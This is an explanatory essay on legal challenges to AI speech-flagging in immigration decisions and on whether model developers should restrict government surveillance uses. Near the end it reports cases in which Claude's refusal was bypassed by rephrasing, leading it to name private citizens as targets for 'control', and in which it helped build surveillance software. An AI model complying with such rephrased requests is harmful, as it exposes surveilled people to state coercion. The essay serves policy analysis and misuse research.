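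Equality law may help her lawyer more. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force couldn't rely on the seller's assurances when the seller kept the relevant data secret. The same duty applies to the Home Office, with some exceptions for immigration. Her lawyer could cite the case to ask whether anyone had tested a speech classifier on the dialects of the people it screens.

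If the Home Office refuses to extend the student's stay, it sends her a letter giving its reasons. She usually has 14 days to request an administrative review, in which a different Home Office official looks for errors, mostly using the evidence the first official had. An independent tribunal hears a full appeal only in certain cases, such as those involving human rights or asylum. Otherwise she must ask for judicial review, where a judge decides only whether the refusal was lawful. If the official had the whole post and ignored the second sentence, she has a good argument. If the system had stored only the first sentence, she should send the full post with her review request and separately ask the Home Office to correct its data.

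### Canada

Canada has rules written specifically for government decisions. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal software that makes an administrative decision or an assessment that contributes to one. It can therefore apply to a flag that an official reviews later. Departments fill in a questionnaire that assigns each system an impact level:

| Level | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
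|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Departments must publish the assessment, test the system for bias and errors, explain decisions to the people affected, and tell them how to challenge the result. Systems at higher levels need more outside review. A tool that helps to refuse residence permits on security grounds ought to be at level III or above, since a refusal can end someone's studies. But the department answers the questionnaire itself, and the directive is a policy enforced mainly within government. It doesn't bind city police or provincial welfare offices.

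Canadian judges have paid more attention to the officer's reasons than to the software. The immigration department has used Chinook, a tool that displays many applications in a spreadsheet and can highlight keywords. The department says Chinook contains no AI. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that relying on Chinook was unfair. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision and held that using software, even AI, didn't by itself make the process unfair. The court focused on whether the decision was reasonable, the usual test since the Supreme Court's *Vavilov* ruling in 2019.

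This approach works well if the reasons show that the officer misread the post, but badly if a hidden flag led the officer to look for another ground for refusal, because the written reasons may then be reasonable. Applicants also have trouble proving what the software did, since the department hasn't routinely kept the working notes that officers make in Chinook.

*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) gives applicants a stronger argument about accuracy. An Indigenous prisoner challenged the prison service's use of psychological tests to assess his risk, because nobody had shown that the tests were accurate for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners. The court didn't require proof that the tests were biased, because the service had known of the concern for years and hadn't investigated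 it. The duty comes from a prison law and doesn't apply directly to immigration, but the court's reasoning would support an argument that officials shouldn't rely on a classifier they have never tested on Moroccan Arabic.

If the student applies to extend her study permit, an immigration officer decides the application. When the officer doubts her honesty or relies on outside information she couldn't have expected, fairness generally requires the officer to warn her and let her reply. That would be the best time to send the full post. A refusal letter may contain only standard phrases, so she should request the officer's notes.

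No tribunal hears appeals against study permit refusals. She can ask the department to reconsider, but this doesn't extend the deadline for going to the Federal Court, which is normally 15 days for a decision made inside Canada. She needs the court's permission to bring the case. If she wins, the judge will usually send the application to a different officer instead of granting the permit. She can also ask the department to correct her file under the Privacy Act. If it refuses, she can require it to attach a note of the correction she asked for, so that the next officer who reads about a threat to "blow up" an office also reads about the emails.

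## Whether model developers should restrict these uses

A court usually sees a wrong flag only after it has harmed someone. The company that supplies the model can act earlier by refusing to let an agency use it to screen speech. Most developers publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models, and can cut off customers who break them.

These policies are long and general, so it helps to test them all on the same request. Suppose an immigration agency wants a model to flag hostile posts by visa holders, and promises that an analyst will review every flag before anyone acts on it.

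### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would have to refuse the request under its standard terms. The version of its *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 bars customers from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations". The ban covers posts already collected as well as live monitoring. It also covers building tools for such surveillance, so a contractor couldn't have Claude write the screening software and then run it on another model.

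This ban applies even if an analyst is involved. Under a separate part of the policy, on "high-risk" recommendations, an agency may use Claude to help determine someone's immigration status or benefits if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and can change it, and if the agency tells the person affected that it used AI. Police may not use Claude even to suggest whether to investigate, arrest or charge someone, with or without these safeguards.

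A caseworker could therefore ask Claude whether the student's application meets the requirements for a permit, but not whether her posts are hostile. The policy allows analysis that people have agreed to, but it doesn't define consent. Its examples are fraud checks on a financial account and apps that a user has opted into. An agency might argue that the student agreed to the search when she listed her accounts on a visa form, but someone who can't get a visa without listing her accounts has far less choice than the people in those examples.

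The rules on review and disclosure also have a gap, because they exempt internal "summarization, or analysis" that isn't the final recommendation. An agency could call a flag a mere lead, as Homeland Security did with its ELITE tool, and tell the student nothing. Where the duty to disclose applies, it goes further than M-25-21, the US memorandum on high-impact AI, which has no separate duty to notify. But the agency doesn't have to name the model or identify the flagged post.

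The duty is wider than it was a year earlier, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) required human review and disclosure only for "consumer-facing" uses. An office that used Claude internally to assess benefit claims could have argued that it was exempt. The 2026 text has no such limit. The 2025 update also rewrote the law enforcement rules, because earlier versions had listed exceptions for back-office and analytical tools that made it hard to tell what was allowed. Anthropic described the new wording as clearer but no stricter or looser. A lawyer needs the wording in force on the date of the flag, which archives can help to establish. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, for example, records a copy of the November text captured on 21 October.

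Anthropic can also change its rules by contract for selected government customers. A December 2025 version of its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers, including the agency's legal powers, its safeguards against mistakes and how much independent oversight it has. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what such a contract may allow, and keeps the bans on domestic surveillance and censorship. It is unclear how these terms apply to screening a foreign student's posts, which might count as foreign intelligence while she applies from Morocco and as domestic surveillance once she arrives. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and outsiders can't tell from the policy which agencies have such contracts.

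### OpenAI

OpenAI might approve the request. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions" without human review in areas that include migration, law enforcement and essential government services. The promised analyst would satisfy that rule. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), covered only "high-stakes decisions". The new wording extends to other steps that materially affect a person's rights, so it could stop an agency from automatically freezing an application before anyone reviews the flag.

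Two other rules are harder to satisfy. Customers need OpenAI's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. This rule clearly covers ICE, though an office that only issues residence permits might argue that it does neither policing nor intelligence. Customers must also "never" classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and a hostility score based on the student's 500 posts does that. But OpenAI can exempt approved partners from "certain restrictions", which the policy doesn't specify.

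OpenAI applies a separate document, its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, to police and security customers. It rules out domestic uses that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them because of those traits. It also rules out retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. It requires human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output.

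The result depends on what the agency means by "hostile". If the word includes criticism of a war, the model would infer political opinions that the agency then uses against people, which the principles forbid. If the agency looks only for threats of violence, neither rule prohibits this. Anthropic's standard policy bars the monitoring in both cases.

The principles leave open who is protected and which speech counts as lawful. The limits on sensitive traits and retaliation come under the heading of mass domestic surveillance, which covers people within a government's jurisdiction. That includes a student already in Boston, but probably not an applicant in Morocco. The ban on retaliation protects only the *lawful* exercise of rights, and the US government maintains that it may revoke a visa over speech, so OpenAI would have to take a position on a question that the appeals courts haven't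 settled. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", but it commits to sharing these precedents only within the company, so the student's lawyer couldn't read them.

### Other developers and open-weight licences

Other developers' rules range from a ban to no restriction. The table includes licences for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Developers revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

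| Rules | Most relevant part | Could the agency go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's prohibited use policy (December 2024) | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | No, unless Google makes an exception for a substantial public benefit |
| Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI (2025) | No ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking without valid consent | Not continuously; a single check is less clear |
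| Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models (2025) | No inferring of sensitive information without a legal right to do so | Yes, if the law allows it |
| xAI's acceptable use policy (January 2025) | Obey the law, respect privacy and don't harm people | Probably, if the law allows it |
| Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence | No limits on purpose | Yes |
| Licence for BLOOM, an open multilingual model (2022) | No use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as predicting crime by "text profiling" | No |

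BLOOM's licence most directly addresses an agency's use of a model to flag speech, but BLOOM is far too old to be an agency's first choice. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a written policy, under the Apache licence. An agency that OpenAI turned away could download that model and use it for the same job.

### The conflict over "any lawful use"

Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's surveillance rules had frustrated the Trump administration and federal law enforcement agencies, according to KnowTechie's *Anthropic says no to AI surveillance in Trump's America*. Of the disputes between developers and the US government, this one is the closest to speech screening.

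Anthropic then had a larger conflict with the Defense Department, which had used Claude since 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

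Two courts have since reached opposite results on two versions of this designation. On 27 August, a federal judge in California held that one version was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, but it can't use other powers to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

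On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge thought the law was about suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, and that its history concerned hostile states. She didn't think it covered a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

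Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic might not help the student, because the term it defended bars mass surveillance "of Americans", which probably doesn't include a Moroccan on a student visa.

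OpenAI reached an agreement with the Defense Department instead. OpenAI's statement on the deal lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". But the contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", and it bans the independent direction of weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A change in department policy could therefore change that limit. OpenAI argues that its approach protects better than relying mainly on usage policies, which it says other developers do. Because the agreement covers only the Defense Department, its red lines don't automatically bind ICE or the State Department.

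A proposal from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, could matter more for immigration. According to ExecutiveGov, its draft contract clause of March 2026 would give agencies an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and prevent sellers from restricting that use by contract or technical means. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that the clause would also override a seller's commercial terms, even if the government had already accepted them. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* defines "government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA. If an immigration agency bought a model under this clause, the developer's ban on surveillance would no longer apply, and only the law would limit how the agency used the model.

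### Reasons for a developer to refuse

Error rates are the most obvious reason to restrict these uses. In the earlier example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless people produced more than 99 wrong flags for every correct one. A developer can reasonably refuse a customer who would cancel visas based on such flags. The case for refusal is weaker if the customer only uses the flags to decide which files to read first, and an agency could rebut it with a good test showing that the classifier makes few errors.

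Developers also know things about their models that an agency doesn't, such as when a hosted model changes and how its versions differ. When OpenAI's software flags one of its own users as possibly violent, people review the context because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance", according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Banned users can appeal. A company that takes these precautions when closing an account has good reason to demand at least as much when a state revokes a visa.

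But the developer hasn't seen the agency's posts or tested the agency's definition, and neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives a false positive rate for screening speech. The developer's knowledge is therefore a better reason to require a test than to impose a permanent ban. At a hearing in May, one of the two judges who ruled for the Pentagon called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and both treated its unpredictability as a reason for the government to distrust it. An official who accepts that reasoning should also hesitate to punish someone because of a model's flag.

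Weak appeal rights give developers a further reason to restrict these uses. Courts normally won't hear a challenge from a first-time visa applicant abroad, so the developer may be the only party outside the government that can prevent a mistake in her case. Restrictions can't give her a remedy after a mistake, since she isn't a party to the developer's contract and can't enforce it. The developer could also waive its rules for a valuable customer without her ever finding out.

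The effect on lawful speech is a better reason for restricting these uses than any of the others, because it doesn't depend on the model being wrong. But it is uncertain how much one company's refusal would help. The staff member at Stanford's student newspaper who held back an article about a vigil was afraid of the government, whatever software it used. A refusal protects speech only if the programme shrinks or the agency drops it as a result.

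### Whether elected governments should decide

The main argument against restriction is that voters didn't choose the executives of AI companies and can't vote them out. In its principles, OpenAI leaves the question of how governments use AI to "accountable democratic institutions" and not to "a small group of private actors". The same power that lets Anthropic ban surveillance would let a company refuse to help police find threats against mosques, and people who like the ban might object to that refusal.

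But a minister's wishes aren't in themselves a democratic decision, because courts and legislatures are accountable institutions too. Three federal trial courts have found that US policies on noncitizens' speech violate the First Amendment or probably do. A developer therefore can't settle the question by deferring to democracy while the appeals are pending. It must still make a choice that affects people either way, whether it supplies the model or withholds it.

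Critics also warn that restrictions would give private firms a veto. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. A benefits office that relied on a model to process payments would face the same uncertainty, since people could go unpaid if the vendor switched the model off.

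The worry is well founded where a vendor can change or withdraw a model that is already in use. It is much weaker where the vendor states its limits before the customer signs, because the customer can then buy from someone else. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic for most of its classified work in about six months, so the company's refusal did not amount to much of a veto. A refusal would be closer to a veto if every leading developer adopted the same ban. According to Constantin, a June 2026 presidential memo requires vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. A developer could address most of that concern by promising long notice before it changes or withdraws a model, while keeping its limits on use.

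Restrictions can also block legitimate threat detection. Anthropic's ban extends to "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" and has no stated exception for a warrant or an emergency. Suppose police receive a credible bomb threat and have one night to read a suspect's 5,000 posts in Moroccan Arabic. Under the standard policy they couldn't use Claude, although a social media company could use it to moderate the same posts. A rule that allowed analysis of a named suspect's posts but prohibited screening everyone with a visa would avoid much of this problem, and a larger share of flags would be correct.

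### When the agency can use another model

If a developer refuses these uses, the agency may just switch to a worse model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards or enforcement got in their way (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

Whether refusing then does more harm than good depends on how much less accurate the best substitute is and how likely the agency is to abandon the programme. Suppose an agency screens a million harmless visa holders. The developer's model would wrongly flag 1% of them, or 10,000 people, and the best substitute would wrongly flag 2%, or 20,000. If the developer refuses, the agency either abandons the programme, with probability *q*, or uses the substitute, so the expected number of wrong flags is 20,000 × (1 − *q*). Refusing reduces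 the expected number of wrong flags only if *q* is above 50%. If the substitute wrongly flags 1.2%, *q* needs to be above only about 17%.

In general, refusal reduces wrong flags if *q* is greater than 1 − (the developer's false positive rate ÷ the substitute's). In the study of German TikTok comments, the false positive rates were 15% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for the open model Qwen3.5, so the break-even value of *q* is about 38%. This comparison is rough because Qwen3.5 also found more of the hostile comments. As open models improve, a refusal harms the people who are screened less.

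The calculation counts only mistakes. If the agency is searching for lawful criticism, every correct flag also does harm, and people may be better off with a substitute tool that misses more of it. The argument about worse tools therefore applies to searches for real threats but largely fails for searches for "hostile attitudes".

Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. One Chinese intelligence office that once needed many teams of analysts now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If a model's refusal makes an agency pay for analysts again, the agency will probably screen fewer people, even if it doesn't stop screening altogether.

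### Supplying the model on conditions

A developer could also supply the model only to agencies that accept conditions. These would address the problems that make a flag hard to trust or answer:

| Condition | What it would prevent | How the developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| A definition limited to threats or other unlawful acts | Screening for opinions | Approve the prompt and any change to it |
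| Published error rates for each language and dialect | Reliance on an untested system | Require an outside tester's results before launch |
| Notice to the person, with the post, before a punitive decision | Accusations that nobody can answer | Have an auditor read a sample of cases |
| Logs open to inspectors and courts | Hidden or expanded use | Make access a term of the contract |
| Advance notice before the model changes or the service ends | Outdated tests and sudden shutdowns | This duty falls on the developer itself |

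Current policies contain parts of this. Anthropic requires review and disclosure for high-risk recommendations. OpenAI's principles require AI that is "reliable enough for the purpose" and mention audit logs where the risk warrants them. Neither company requires an agency to publish an error rate.

An agency can fairly keep the prompt secret because publishing it could help dangerous people avoid the system, but publishing a false positive rate for Moroccan Arabic would not help anyone do that. Critics of screening object, more seriously, that safeguards can make a bad system look acceptable, as Green argued about human review. A developer would also be judging its own paying customer. An outside auditor with the power to suspend the service would reduce both problems.

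No conditions would make a search for "hostile attitudes" acceptable, because testers have no standard to measure errors against and the opinions it finds may be lawful, so it is better for developers to refuse that request. For threats of violence, supplying a model on these conditions is easier to defend than banning the use completely or signing a contract for any lawful use.

### How far developers can enforce their rules

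The most detailed evidence on enforcement comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts the company had banned. Several of the account holders did almost exactly what the test request describes. A commercial surveillance firm gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with confidence ratings. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A Chinese contractor had Claude score news and social media content by political sensitivity for government briefings.

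Claude's refusals did not reliably prevent these uses. In one Chinese case, it refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions. Claude refused Iranian users' explicit requests for profiling, but its safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance software. A request such as "rate the tone of these 25 posts" looks harmless without information about who is asking and why.

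A developer that trains its model to refuse more often would create other errors. The model might decline to help a researcher who studies threats, or a lawyer who wants to test whether the student was flagged correctly. If it refuses to assess only some of the posts an agency submits, the results also become harder to interpret.

Banning an account works better against users who need the hosted model every day. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many were used to screen speech. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes dossiers on phone users without checking for a court order. Anthropic concedes that closing his account didn't affect the finished system, because it runs on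 the government's own machines with local models.

The report covers only operations Anthropic caught, and it gives no error rates for Claude's flags. Its cases come mostly from users who had reason to hide what they were doing. A Western immigration agency is more likely to ask for permission or buy from a contractor.

Contractors make the rules harder to apply. Anthropic's policy covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, resellers and other companies' products. But the developer may see only a contractor's account and a stream of posts, and the public may not know which model the contractor uses. Homeland Security's description of the ICE tip-sorting system mentions commercially available language models but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell which developer's policy applies. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its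 models, but not for every application with a model built in. A monitoring platform could use an OpenAI model without that approval, although a police customer's use of the platform would still need OpenAI's permission.

Classified and private deployments are harder still, because the developer may have no access to the prompts. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its view of highly sensitive work may "appropriately be limited" and relies on government oversight officials to monitor what it can't see. That works if an inspector has the authority, the logs and enough technical knowledge, but otherwise the developer has to trust the customer's account of how the model is used.

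Journalists can sometimes reveal uses that a developer can't see. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military's Unit 8200 after the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft cut it off.

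A developer that has released a model's weights can't cut off a user by closing an account. It could sue over a breach of a licence such as BLOOM's if it learned of the breach and could afford the case, but a government that runs a model on its own machines leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. The Apache licence doesn't prohibit using a model to screen speech.

The student's lawyer should still ask which model flagged her post and under what contract. If the agency used a hosted model in breach of the developer's rules, a complaint to the developer might stop the screening sooner than a lawsuit would. The complaint wouldn't restore her visa, so she would have to challenge the decision separately, within the usual deadline.
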